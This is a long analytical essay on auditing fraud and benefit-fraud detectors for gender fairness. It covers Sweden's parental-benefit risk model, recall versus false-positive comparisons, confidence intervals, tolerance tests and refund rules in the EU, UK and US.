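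Recall could therefore be estimated, though not counted directly. The methodology gives ratios for selection, false positives and precision, and adds that the model was more likely to miss men who had made a mistake than women who had. A ratio for recall follows from the others. The number of mistakes the model finds in a group is the number of people it selects times its precision, so

recall = (share of the group selected × precision) ÷ mistake rate

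The model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select a woman as a man, and its precision was 1.08 times higher for men. It therefore correctly selected women at more than about 1.39 times the rate for men (1.5 / 1.08). Since the random checks found that women made no more mistakes than men, women's recall must have been at least about 1.4 times men's.

| Measure | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
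| Chance of selection by the model | more than 1.5 times as high |
| False-positive rate | more than 1.7 times as high |
| Precision | about 0.93 times as high |
| Recall (worked out from the other figures) | at least about 1.4 times as high |

The random group was fairly small, with about 587 women and 460 men, so the mistake rates are uncertain. But equal recall would have required women to make mistakes 1.39 times as often as men, roughly 34% of the time against 25%. The sampling error on a difference between groups of this size is about 3 percentage points, so the checks would very probably have detected a difference of 9 or 10 points.

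Recall was very low for both genders. Arnek and Lovén (2018), two of the agency's own analysts, report in their study of wrong payments, *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning*, that just over 30% of the randomly checked claims in 2017 contained errors. Scaled up to all claimants, that is about 293,000 people. The model selected 5,082, so its recall would have been at most 1.7% even if every selection had been correct. The gap between women and men can therefore have been only about half a percentage point. An auditor who allowed a gap of, for example, 5 points would have passed the model without noticing that it caught women who had made mistakes at a much higher rate than men who had.

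#### Which gender had the complaint

A card-fraud auditor who found that recall was 1.4 times higher for women than for men would report that the detector protects men less well. That conclusion would make no sense in the Swedish case, where being caught gave no protection. A woman who made a mistake and was caught was investigated, while a man who made a similar mistake and was missed kept his money.

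Women who had made no mistake were more clearly wronged, since they were more than 1.7 times as likely to be investigated as men who had made none. Equal opportunity calls for this comparison when being flagged harms people. The reporters also found higher false-positive rates for people with a foreign background, people without a degree and people with below-median incomes. The data came in separate sets for each characteristic, so nobody could check whether, for example, women with a foreign background fared even worse.

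In 2018 the ISF had used another comparison, between a group's share of the mistakes found in random checks and its share of the mistakes found by the model. This is equivalent to testing for recall parity. Suppose women make M_w of all M mistakes, and the model finds T mistakes, T_w of them made by women. The two shares match when T_w ÷ T = M_w ÷ M, which rearranges to T_w ÷ M_w = T ÷ M. The left side is women's recall and the right side is recall for everyone. If those are equal, men's recall must be the same too.

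If women and men erred equally often, women made about 56% of the mistakes but, on the ratios above, about 64% of those the model found. The ISF concluded that the model, as currently designed, did not meet the standard of equal treatment. So recall parity can be a useful check even when flags harm the people flagged. But the ISF treated overrepresentation among the people caught as a burden, whereas in the card-fraud audit it would have counted as better protection.

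Some older evidence also suggests that the model was selecting the wrong claimants. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) reports a randomised experiment from 2006 on the same benefit, in which excess use made up 19% of women's total use and 28% of men's. The experiment predates the data on the model by eleven years and measured the amount of excess use rather than the number of claimants with mistakes, so it can't settle how women and men behaved in 2017.

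#### Mistakes that were not fraud

In the Swedish data, a "positive" is a claim with a mistake, whether deliberate or not. Arnek and Lovén say the checks couldn't show intent, and that the case workers they interviewed often saw people misunderstand the rules or fill in the form wrongly. A correctly flagged claim could therefore come from an honest parent who had got a day wrong.

This also matters for the false-positive rate, which counts parents as wrongly flagged only if their claims had no mistakes. If the criterion should protect everyone who didn't mean to cheat, then some of them are counted as correct detections, and the published ratios don't cover them.

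The agency's estimate of fraud had a similar weakness. Its case workers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of a random sample of applications. The agency then treated every application with two or more such days as intentional, and therefore as fraud. Nearly a quarter of the faulty applications met that threshold. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a threshold of four days would have reduced the share to just over 6%. The agency declined to explain why it chose two days, saying that an explanation would help fraudsters.

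#### The agency's defence

The agency didn't dispute the reporters' analysis but denied that there was a problem. Anders Viseth, its head of analytics, said of the selections that "we do not consider them to be a disadvantage", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*. Viseth added that the models were among the agency's most accurate and that it had to use its resources cost-effectively. A spokesperson said that the system flagged applications, not individuals, that a flag didn't automatically lead to an investigation, and that anyone entitled to the benefit would receive it even if their application was flagged.

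The government took a similar position in Socialdepartementet's *Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (2025), a reply to parliament. In it, the social insurance minister, Anna Tenje, stressed that a person always checks a flagged case before the agency decides it.

Part of this defence is sound. If investigators eventually reach the right answer, an honest parent who is wrongly flagged loses some time and privacy but keeps the benefit. This is a smaller harm than losing a bank account. Arnek and Lovén also confirm that a clearly larger share of the cases selected by the model contained errors than of those selected at random, and the money saved was public.

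But a human check at the end doesn't undo a late payment or an interview with the neighbours. If being investigated were no disadvantage, it wouldn't matter how the agency distributed investigations, and it wouldn't have needed the equal-treatment procedure it had drawn up. When the reporters asked why it had one, it replied only that this was "appropriate". The accuracy defence doesn't address the complaint either, because a model can beat random selection by a wide margin and still pick women too often.

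The procedure itself would have passed the model. Its first step compares a group's share of the people the model selects with its share of the random sample, and fails the model only if the share has doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. Women made up about 56% of the random sample and about 66% of the people selected, which is well within those limits. If a group passes this step, the agency doesn't compare the group's share of the selections with its share of the mistakes found. Neither step measures how often the model flags people who have done nothing wrong.

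#### The withdrawal

On 19 June 2025, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into how the agency handled personal data in its targeted checks on parents and whether this complied with data protection law. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons.

The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. On 18 November, IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case because the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended. IMY did not rule on whether the model had been lawful, and it had never asked about error rates for women and men.

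A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the agency had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI regulation (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*). The agency had no plans to bring it back, because employers now send in data on absences, which it expected to work fairly well. So the withdrawal isn't an admission that the model was unfair. The reporters' figures are from 2017, and the agency refused to release later ones, so the gap may have narrowed or widened in the eight years before it stopped using the model.

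The agency still selects other claims by risk. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), a progress report to the government, describes risk profiles as an integrated part of the agency's work. One profile already in use compares sickness benefit payments with the pay that employers report for the same period. Its flags are based on a conflict between the two records, which is much better evidence than a resemblance to past claimants who made mistakes. A flag would still be punitive for anyone whose employer had filed the wrong figure, and the false-positive rate would still be the one to compare between women and men.

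## Measuring the gap between women and men

If a flag protects the customer, as when a thief uses a stolen card, the auditor must check whether the detector catches the same share of fraud for women as for men. The calculation takes only a few divisions and a subtraction, but several of the auditor's choices can widen, remove or reverse the gap. A business that sees little fraud may have too few cases to measure it.

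### The procedure

Kamalaruban and colleagues describe the calculation for card payments. It comes to five steps:

1. Collect past payments that the model did not see in training, each with its score, its fraud label and the cardholder's recorded gender.
2. Split the payments by gender.
3. Fix the threshold.
4. For each gender, divide the number of frauds that scored at or above the threshold by the number of all frauds.
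5. Subtract one gender's recall from the other's.

The payments have to be new to the model because a model usually does better on the cases it learned from. Ideally, they also come from a later period, since the bank will use the model on future payments. Step 4 leaves out genuine payments, which matter only in step 3 because a bank chooses its threshold with false alarms in mind. Mistakes in the fraud labels or the recorded genders directly affect the result.

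Kamalaruban and colleagues take the absolute value of the difference, but keeping the sign is better because it shows whether women or men get the weaker protection.

For the invented bank, these steps give the 10-point gap in men's favour. The table compares that result with three other reasonable ways of measuring the gap. Every row uses the same score and frauds, and the extra details behind the lower rows are also invented.

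| What the auditor measures | Women | Men | Who is better protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds caught, one threshold for everybody | 60% | 70% | Men, by 10 points |
| Share of frauds caught, FP ratio of 5 for each gender | 55% | 73% | Men, by 18 points |
| Share of the money caught (VDR), one threshold | 82% | 74% | Women, by 8 points |
| Share of defrauded cardholders with at least one fraud caught, one threshold | 85% | 85% | Neither |

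### One threshold or two

At the common threshold, the FP ratio is 6.25 for women and 4.3 for men, so women face more false alarms for each fraud caught. An auditor could object that this makes the recall comparison unequal. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore also calculate recall with a separate threshold for each gender, chosen so that both have the same FP ratio.

To do this at the invented bank, the auditor has to raise the women's threshold and lower the men's. Suppose the detector then catches 550 frauds with 2,750 false alarms on women's cards, and 1,100 frauds with 5,500 false alarms on men's. The totals stay at 1,650 frauds caught and 8,250 false alarms, but the recall gap grows from 10 points to 18.

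If the bank uses one threshold, its customers experience the 10-point gap. The gap would be 18 points if the bank held the FP ratio equal for women and men, which gives some idea of how much less useful the score is for women's payments.

Even for that purpose it's an imperfect measure, because the FP ratio depends on the base rate. A score could work equally well for both genders, giving women and men the same recall and the same false-positive rate at any threshold. Women's FP ratio would still be about 1.5 times men's, because fraud is 1.5 times as common on the men's cards. To equalise the ratios, the auditor would have to set a stricter threshold for women, which would lower their recall and create a gap even though the score worked equally well for both.

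A third option is to fix the false-positive rate. For their bank-account data, Jesus and colleagues choose the threshold that flags 5% of honest applicants and then measure recall. They write that clients in fraud detection typically impose this kind of target because honest customers may leave if the bank flags them. A 5% rate would be far too high for card payments, where the invented bank would raise nearly 50,000 false alarms, about 20 for every actual fraud.

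An auditor who wants to know how a bank treats its customers should start with the threshold the bank uses. Repeating the calculation at a few nearby thresholds is also useful, because banks change their thresholds and the gap can change with them.

### Absolute and normalised gaps

The 10-point gap is an absolute one, 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Kamalaruban and colleagues also compute a normalised gap, which divides the difference by the larger of the two rates:

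normalised gap = |rate for men − rate for women| ÷ the larger of the two rates

For recall at the invented bank, the normalised gap is 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 0.14, which isn't very different from the absolute gap of 0.10. For the false-positive rate, the absolute gap is 0.0090 − 0.0075 = 0.0015, and the normalised gap is 0.0015 ÷ 0.0090, or 0.17.

Normalising makes differences between tiny rates visible. An honest man at this bank is 20% more likely than an honest woman to have a payment flagged, but somebody who saw only the absolute gap of 0.0015 would probably miss this. Kamalaruban and colleagues treat a gap as a problem if it is above 0.05, and the absolute gap in false-positive rates can never be that large at a bank where both rates are below 1%.

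Normalising can also make a small difference look large. In the Swedish benefits model, women's recall was at most about half a percentage point above men's but at least 1.39 times as high, so the normalised gap was at least 0.28, twice that of the invented bank.

The normalised gap also depends on whether the auditor counts frauds caught or frauds missed. The invented bank misses 40% of the frauds on women's cards and 30% of those on men's. The absolute gap is still 10 points, but the normalised gap is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, instead of 0.14. Both figures are correct, so someone who wanted to exaggerate the gap could choose the larger one. The simplest protection is to publish both groups' recall along with the gap, so that readers can calculate either figure.

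### Counts and money

A gap in the value detection rate (VDR) can differ in size or even in direction from a gap in recall.

Suppose the 600 frauds that the bank catches on women's cards average £150 and the 400 it misses average £50. The bank has protected £90,000 out of £110,000, a VDR of 82%. Suppose the 1,050 frauds it catches on men's cards average £120 and the 450 it misses average £100. It has protected £126,000 out of £171,000, a VDR of 74%. The detector misses a larger share of the frauds against women, but those it misses are smaller on average than the ones it misses against men.

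Kamalaruban and colleagues recommend looking at recall and VDR together, because equal recall with unequal VDR means the detector is missing more of the expensive frauds against one gender. Recall still matters because a woman who finds a £50 theft on her statement has to report it, and the amounts alone don't determine how much harm that does compared with a large loss.

VDR is also much less stable than recall. If one of the 400 missed frauds on women's cards had been for £20,000 instead of £50, recall would not have changed, but the bank's VDR for women would have been 69%, not 82%, and women would have been worse protected than men by this measure as well. So an auditor should check whether a VDR gap depends on a handful of large payments before drawing conclusions from it.

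### Payments and cardholders

A thief often uses a stolen card more than once. Payment-level recall counts each fraudulent payment separately, so a victim of ten counts ten times as much as a victim of one.

Suppose the 1,000 frauds on women's cards affect 400 women and the 1,500 on men's cards affect 500 men, which is 2.5 frauds per woman and 3 per man. The detector flags at least one fraud for 340 of the women and 425 of the men, or 85% of each group, so there is no gap when recall is measured per victim. One possible reason is that longer runs of fraud are easier to spot, since the fourth odd purchase in an hour looks more suspicious than the first. Men's higher payment-level recall would then come largely from the later payments in each run.

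Counting a victim as detected when at least one fraudulent payment is flagged is a generous standard, because the bank gets full credit even if the thief used the card nine times before the first flag. A stricter standard would be based on whether the detector flagged the first fraudulent payment, or on how much money was stolen before the first flag.

Kamalaruban and colleagues argue that auditors should look at fairness for cardholders as well as for payments. One option they suggest is a weighted score for how the model handled each person's last 100 payments, with weights based on factors such as the type of purchase. They didn't test this, and they admit that choosing the weights is difficult. They also point out that several people may use one account, so the cardholder on file is not always the person making the payment.

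### Sampling error

All these calculations use a sample of past frauds, and another month's frauds would give slightly different figures. If r is a group's recall and n its number of frauds, the standard error of the gap is

√( r_w(1 − r_w) ÷ n_w + r_m(1 − r_m) ÷ n_m )

where w stands for women and m for men. For the invented bank, this is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,500), or about 1.95 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true gap in 95 samples out of 100. Here it runs from about 6 to 14 points. The detector almost certainly protects women less well, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

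With a tenth as many frauds (100 on women's cards and 150 on men's) and the same recall rates as before, the interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 22 points. The auditor can't tell whether the detector is slightly better for women or much worse.

This formula depends on the number of frauds, not the number of payments. The invented bank has half a million payments for each gender, but its recall figures come from only 1,000 and 1,500 frauds. The false-positive rates come from almost all the payments, so the interval for the gap between them is narrow, about 0.11 to 0.19 percentage points.

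An auditor can also work out in advance how many frauds are enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2r(1 − r) ÷ d²

When recall is near 65%, an auditor needs roughly 1,430 frauds per group to detect a gap of 5 points, about 360 for a gap of 10 points, and about 36,000 for a gap of 1 point. At Europe's average rate of card fraud, finding 1,430 frauds per group would take about 9.3 million payments by women and as many by men, which a large bank has but a small online shop doesn't.

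Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside in 2016. They assumed that the eight numbers their criterion depends on were known, reasoning that samples estimate them very accurately if the groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. That was reasonable for their credit scores, where both people and defaults were plentiful, but outcomes in card fraud are extremely unbalanced.

When a group is very small, even the most extreme result may not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how lopsided a model's decisions about a group must be, given the group's size, before a test can show bias. The calculation is for demographic parity, but recall has the same problem. Suppose a detector catches only 7% of fraud overall and one group has 40 frauds. If its recall for the group were also 7%, it would still miss all 40 by chance more than 5%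 of the time (0.93 to the power of 40 is about 0.055), so the usual test could not detect that a group was getting no protection.

#### Frauds that come in runs

The formulas above treat frauds as independent, but frauds on the same card are not, because a detector that misses the first is more likely to miss the next. In the extreme case, where the detector either catches all of a card's frauds or misses them all, the invented bank's effective sample size would be its 900 defrauded cardholders rather than its 2,500 frauds, and the interval would widen from 6–14 points to about 4–16.

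Other fairness audits have the same problem. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examines whether fairness audits give the same answer when repeated. One of its comparisons of recall by race uses just 43 and 31 hospital readmissions. These came from 38 and 24 patients, because the study's minimum group size counts hospital encounters, not people.

The bootstrap is a simple remedy. The auditor draws cardholders at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample has as many as the original, then recalculates the gap from all their payments. After a thousand or so repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole cardholders instead of single payments keeps each cardholder's run of fraudulent payments together. The same method works for VDR, which has no similarly convenient formula.

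### How large a gap is too large

With enough data, almost any gap is statistically significant. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four kinds of model to predict reoffending from 250,000 American records and compared the results for black and white people. The p-values were reported as zero for equal opportunity gaps of 4 to 9 points, but also for a 2-point gap in the share of people with a favourable prediction. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true gap were zero, so it doesn't measure whether the gap matters. Joshi's p-values are probably also too small, because the calculation treats 250 rounds of training and testing as independent samples, although any two rounds shared more than 99% of their training data.

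Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether the true gap exceeds a tolerance, the largest gap that the auditor has decided in advance to accept. Their strictest method calculates the smallest gap compatible with the data at a given confidence level, and certifies a violation only if that lower bound is above the tolerance.

At the invented bank, a simple version of the lower bound is 10 − 1.645 × 1.95, or about 6.8 points at 95% confidence. The bank has therefore broken a tolerance of 5 points, but the auditor can't certify that it has broken a tolerance of 8, even though the measured gap is 10. Tang and colleagues apply their method to COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. At 90% confidence, its precision was at least 2.5 points higher for black defendants than for white ones. That gap breaks a tolerance of 1 point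 but not one of 3 points, so the verdict depends on the choice of tolerance, which statistics can't determine.

Tang and colleagues also distinguish certifying a violation from screening for early signs of one. A regulator about to fine a bank should worry most about accusing it wrongly, while the bank's own staff, who only have to decide whether to look further, should worry more about missing a violation. The screening tests are more sensitive but give many more false warnings. In a simulation of 26 groups that were all exactly at the tolerance, the strict method wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive screening method did so in 90%.

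Two of their assumptions fit fraud badly. They assume that observations are independent, but repeated frauds on one card are not. They also assume that the auditor knows the comparison group's rate much more precisely than the rate under test. But an auditor estimates men's recall from about as many frauds as women's, so both estimates contribute to the error. The interval for the difference, calculated with the formula above, accounts for the error in both estimates.

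To show that the gap is acceptable, the auditor needs the whole interval to lie inside the tolerance, a check statisticians call an equivalence test. Failing to certify a violation isn't enough. With 250 frauds and an interval of −2 to 22 points, an audit of the invented bank couldn't establish whether the gap was within a tolerance of 5 points.

Auditors who leave out the confidence interval around the gap risk publishing a verdict that a rerun would change. *Same Model, Different People* reports 60 pass-or-fail verdicts that used a limit of 0.05. For 17 of them, the 95% interval around the gap included 0.05, and 6 of these 17 changed when the same model ran with different numerical settings, such as lower precision. None of the other 43 changed. But the result of an equivalence test could still change when the interval excluded the limit. One gap between women and men had an interval of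 3.2 to 4.6 points, inside the 5-point margin. Compressing the model to 8-bit numbers raised the p-value for equivalence from 0.0012 to 0.089, and the model no longer passed.

### The 2024 audit

Kamalaruban and colleagues describe their study as the first bias audit of transaction fraud models. Five of the seven authors worked for Featurespace, which also funded the research. The team trained models on two public datasets of simulated card payments using LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees. They didn't test Featurespace's own product.

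The first dataset, Sparkov, covers 1,000 cardholders and 800 merchants in 2019 and 2020. The second, IBMCard, comes from an IBM simulation in which 2,000 American cardholders travel and shop over several decades. Fraud was rare in both, so the researchers discarded most of the genuine training payments until fraud made up nearly 5% of the rest. They trained each model ten times, using a different random seed each time, and tested the models on 556,000 Sparkov payments and 4.8 million IBMCard payments. Each model had two versions, with and without gender as an input.

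They first set the threshold to give an FP ratio of 5 over all customers. At that setting, the gaps in recall and VDR between women and men were below their cut-off of 0.05 in both datasets, even after normalising. The gaps in precision and false-positive rate exceeded it only after normalising.

The researchers then gave each gender its own threshold, and at low FP ratios the gaps in recall and VDR exceeded 0.05 in both datasets. On the IBMCard data this already happened at a ratio of 5, where the common threshold had shown no gap. Base rates may partly explain this, since the normalised gap between women's and men's fraud rates was 10% in the IBMCard test data and only 2% in Sparkov's. At very low FP ratios, recall fell for everyone, which the researchers think may have shrunk the gap again.

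Removing gender from the inputs did not reduce the gaps, probably because other inputs reveal it, as Hardt and colleagues had warned.

The audit calls a gap "significant" if it is above 0.05. The researchers took this cut-off from an earlier benchmark of fairness methods, and it is not a statistical test. How often chance alone would produce such a gap depends on the number of frauds in the test data, which the paper doesn't give. If a detector had a 66% chance of catching each fraud for both genders, and the test data held 1,000 frauds on women's cards and 1,500 on men's, chance would produce a gap above 0.05 in either direction only about 1% of the time. With 100 and 150 frauds, it would do so about 41% of the time.

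Averaging ten training runs doesn't solve this. All ten models were tested on the same payments, so the runs show how much the results vary with the random seed but not how much they would vary with a different set of frauds.

The cardholder counts are also puzzling. The researchers say that no cardholder appears in more than one part of the IBMCard data, and that the training, validation and test sets contain 3,693, 1,273 and 1,173 cardholders. That makes 6,139, about three times the 2,000 in the dataset. Perhaps the researchers counted cards, since one person can hold several. In that case, some people may have had one card in the training data and another in the test data, and the results could slightly overstate the model's performance.

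A more basic limit is that both datasets are simulated. Women and men differ in them only in the ways the simulation makes them differ, so the audit can show that a measuring method works and that the choice of method changes the answer, but not how large the gap is at any real bank. Kamalaruban and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may miss the complexity of real payments. They also take the agreement between the two datasets as a sign that their findings generalise, but agreement between two simulations is weak evidence about real fraud.

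### Audits since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of recall for women and men on real card payments. The later studies each lack some part of that comparison.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), from a project with Mastercard, includes gender, but its million customers are synthetic and its models predict spending, not fraud. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) covers card fraud, using a simulator built from real transactions, but compares customers by continent. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026), Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, including one from the Swiss bank UBS, write that hardly anyone has examined money-laundering detectors for fairness.

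*Detecting and mitigating bias according to the European AI Act* (van der Pol, 2026), a master's thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, is the closest thing to a successor and uses real fraud data, though not payment data. It audits the model that a Dutch telecom company uses to decide whether to accept orders for SIM-only contracts and cheap handsets. "Fraud" here includes customers who couldn't pay. A flagged applicant can be refused a phone contract, so the setting is punitive and equal opportunity would call for comparing false-positive rates. The thesis instead measures recall, using the same normalised gap as Kamalaruban and colleagues, and the result shows how little we may learn from a real dataset.

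The test data contained 43,287 orders. Recall was 8.2% for women (including the few customers of unknown gender) and 7.1% for men. Judging by the published rates, the model caught 31 of 376 frauds by women and 52 of 729 by men.

The absolute gap is 1.1 points and the normalised gap is 0.135, which would count as a "significant" bias by the 2024 audit's cut-off of 0.05. But van der Pol also ran Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a split between caught and missed frauds at least as uneven as this one. The p-value was 0.55, so if there were no real difference between women and men, a gap at least this large would still turn up more than half the time. Van der Pol cites the 2024 audit for the 0.05 significance level, but the audit used 0.05 as a limit on the gap itself. The gap is therefore significant by the audit's cut-off but not by Fisher's test.

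Van der Pol concludes that the model has no significant gender bias, which is true in the statistical sense. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 4.5 points. Recall is only about 7%, so a true gap of 4 points would mean the model catches one gender's fraud at well over one and a half times the other's rate. The model caught 83 frauds in total, too few to rule out a gap that large.

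Van der Pol tested recall for nine characteristics and found only one gap with a p-value below 0.05. Recall was 4.6% for customers from postcodes with low risk scores and 9.0% for those from postcodes with high risk scores (p = 0.008). But the more tests an auditor runs, the more likely one is to look significant by luck. The usual cautious correction, which Joshi applies when testing two rates at once, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With nine tests the limit is 0.0056, so the postcode gap is narrowly not significant.

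## What a recall gap means for customers

Suppose an auditor has made all these checks and the invented bank's gap is real. The detector misses 40% of the frauds on women's cards and 30% of those on men's, so women are worse off by recall. But men are worse off when missed frauds are counted per payment. Each group makes 500,000 payments, and the detector misses 450 frauds on men's cards and 400 on women's, which is 90 per 100,000 payments for men and 80 for women.

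### Protection and exposure

The figures disagree because thieves attack men's cards more often at this bank:

missed frauds per payment = base rate × (1 − recall)

For women, this is 0.20% × 40%, or 0.08%. For men, it is 0.30% × 30%, or 0.09%.

Recall measures how likely the bank is to step in once a thief has used a customer's card. Missed frauds per payment measures how much undetected fraud she can expect in total, which depends on the thieves as well as the bank.

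Recall is usually the better figure for judging whether the bank treats its customers equally, because the bank chooses the detector but not whom thieves attack. Equal exposure would also be an odd target, because the bank could reach it by catching only 55% of the frauds on women's cards, which would leave 450 missed frauds for each gender and help nobody. If it instead raised women's recall to 70%, women's missed frauds would fall to 300, or 60 per 100,000 payments. Men would be no worse off, but the gap in exposure would grow from 10 to 30 per 100,000.

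But the bank has some influence over the base rate. For instance, if it asks women for extra proof of identity on online payments more often than it asks men, it is partly responsible for men's higher base rate. An auditor who looked only at recall would miss that.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also count negative predictive value, the share of passed payments that are genuine, as a measure of protection. At the invented bank, it is slightly higher for women, at 99.92% against 99.91%, while recall is higher for men. Negative predictive value is close to a measure of exposure, since nearly all payments pass. The gap between men and women was also very small in the 2024 audit, and it would be small at almost any bank, because missed frauds are a tiny share of passed payments.

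A customer's exposure to missed fraud also depends on how many payments they make. If a typical woman made 1,000 payments over a few years and a typical man made 800, she would suffer 0.8 missed frauds on average and he would suffer 0.72, even though his rate per payment would be higher.

### Who pays for a missed fraud

A missed fraud hurts the customer more if the bank doesn't refund the money. Most refund rules treat unauthorised payments differently from scams.

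#### The European Union

EU law requires unauthorised payments to be refunded by the end of the next business day. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026), a press release on a judgment of 15 October, describes a Polish woman who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a fake copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the thief took about €700. She told the bank the next day, but it refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent.

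The court ruled that a bank can't withhold the refund for that reason. It may do so only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The bank can later try to recover the money from a negligent customer, but it has to prove the negligence.

A new Payment Services Regulation would change these rules. EU governments adopted their position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, which means the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

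The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) is less generous on unauthorised payments than the October judgment. A bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence could withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigated, provided it gave the customer its reasons in writing. If it still believed the customer was at fault, it could refuse the refund.

Customers would gain more protection against scams. If a fraudster used a bank's phone number or email address to pose as the bank, the bank would have to refund the full amount to a consumer who promptly told the bank and the police. The bank could refuse only if it proved fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. The rule doesn't cover a fraudster who poses as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser.

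Another article of the text would tie refunds to detection. If a bank's monitoring gave it objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, the bank would have to suspend the payment. If it let the payment through, the customer would bear no loss. Suppose a man and a woman fall for the same fake investment scheme. The detector gives his transfer a high score and hers a low one, and the bank allows both. He has a good claim to a refund, but hers is weaker because nothing alerted the bank. If the detector misses fraud against women more often, they could therefore get refunds less often. A high score wouldn't always be enough for a refund, since the text also states that an unusual payment isn't suspicious for that reason alone.

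#### The United Kingdom and the United States

In 2017, before it left the EU, the UK adopted the EU's rules on unauthorised payments into law and capped a customer's liability for an ordinary card theft at £35. For scams, it has gone further than the EU. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, according to a summary by the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule. The customer may have to bear a £100 excess, and refunds are capped at £85,000.

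In the 18 months to March 2026, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases that the rule covers, according to the regulator's data. Consumers made about 438,300 claims, but only 301,500 (69%) were in scope. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* puts reimbursement across all claims at 65%, up from 54% before the rule.

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a debit cardholder's liability to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing, and to $500 if they report it later. If they still haven't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, they can lose everything the thief takes from then on. Neither law gives customers a general right to a refund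 if a fraudster tricks them into sending the money themselves.

#### Where the losses end up

Customers with a legal right to a refund don't always get all their money back. EBA and ECB report that users bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024. The share ranged from as low as 12% in some countries to over 87% in others, though all apply the same EU directive. The two authorities suggest that differences in liability rules and in how well complaints procedures work may explain the range. For bank transfers, users bore about 85% of €2.2 billion in losses, which the EBA (2025) attributes mainly to scams. So a missed card fraud may cost a customer little in one country and the whole amount in another, and a missed scam usually costs the customer most of the money.

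Refund rules also affect how hard banks try to prevent fraud. Hardt and colleagues wanted lenders to bear the cost of a poor score, and a refund similarly shifts the cost of a missed fraud to the bank. Frontier Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the British scheme, estimated that it had cut losses from scam payments by £73 million a year, with the biggest improvements at the firms that had been doing worst. UK Finance, however, counted a 19% rise in this kind of fraud in 2025. Frontier dated each scam by when the payment was made, while UK Finance used the date the claim was closed. Frontier's method therefore undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims often report late. The true effect is probably smaller than £73 million, but how much smaller is hard to say.

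### What a refund leaves out

Refunds can take time to arrive. The British firms closed 82% of scam claims within five business days and 98% within 35 (seven weeks). If the wait makes a customer late with rent and brings a penalty, the draft EU regulation leaves that further loss to the contract between the customer and the bank.

The British firms rejected 3% of refund claims because they thought the customer had not taken enough care. The Polish customer had to sue over €700, and the Court of Justice cited the cost and inconvenience of such a case as one reason for its ruling. A refund also does not relieve the distress of someone who has spent months talking to a romance scammer.

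A customer's expected loss therefore depends on four things, only one of which is recall:

expected loss per payment = base rate × (1 − recall) × average amount missed × share not refunded

At the invented bank, missed frauds average £50 on women's cards and £100 on men's. Before refunds, missed fraud costs women an average of 4p per payment and men 9p. But if the bank refunds 95% of the money to men and only 85% to women, perhaps because it more often accuses women of carelessness, women lose 0.6p per payment and men lose 0.45p. An audit of the detector alone would not find this second unfairness, because it comes from the refunds.

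### Equal recall, unequal money

A bank that reports equal recall for men and women may still protect one gender's money much better. Suppose a bank checks 1,000 scam transfers by women and 1,000 by men. In each group, 800 transfers are for £100 and 200 are for £600, a total of £200,000. The bank stops every transfer its detector flags.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| £100 scams caught | 680 of 800 | 560 of 800 |
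| £600 scams caught | 20 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| All scams caught | 700 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| Money protected | £80,000 | £140,000 |
| Value detection rate (VDR) | 40% | 70% |
| Money lost | £120,000 | £60,000 |

The detector passes a recall parity test perfectly. But it misses nearly all of the large scams against women, who lose twice as much as men. This could happen if the large scams against men were mostly fake investments that went to a few known accounts, while those against women were romance scams in which the victim had already sent the fraudster money several times. (That is only an illustration of how it might happen.)

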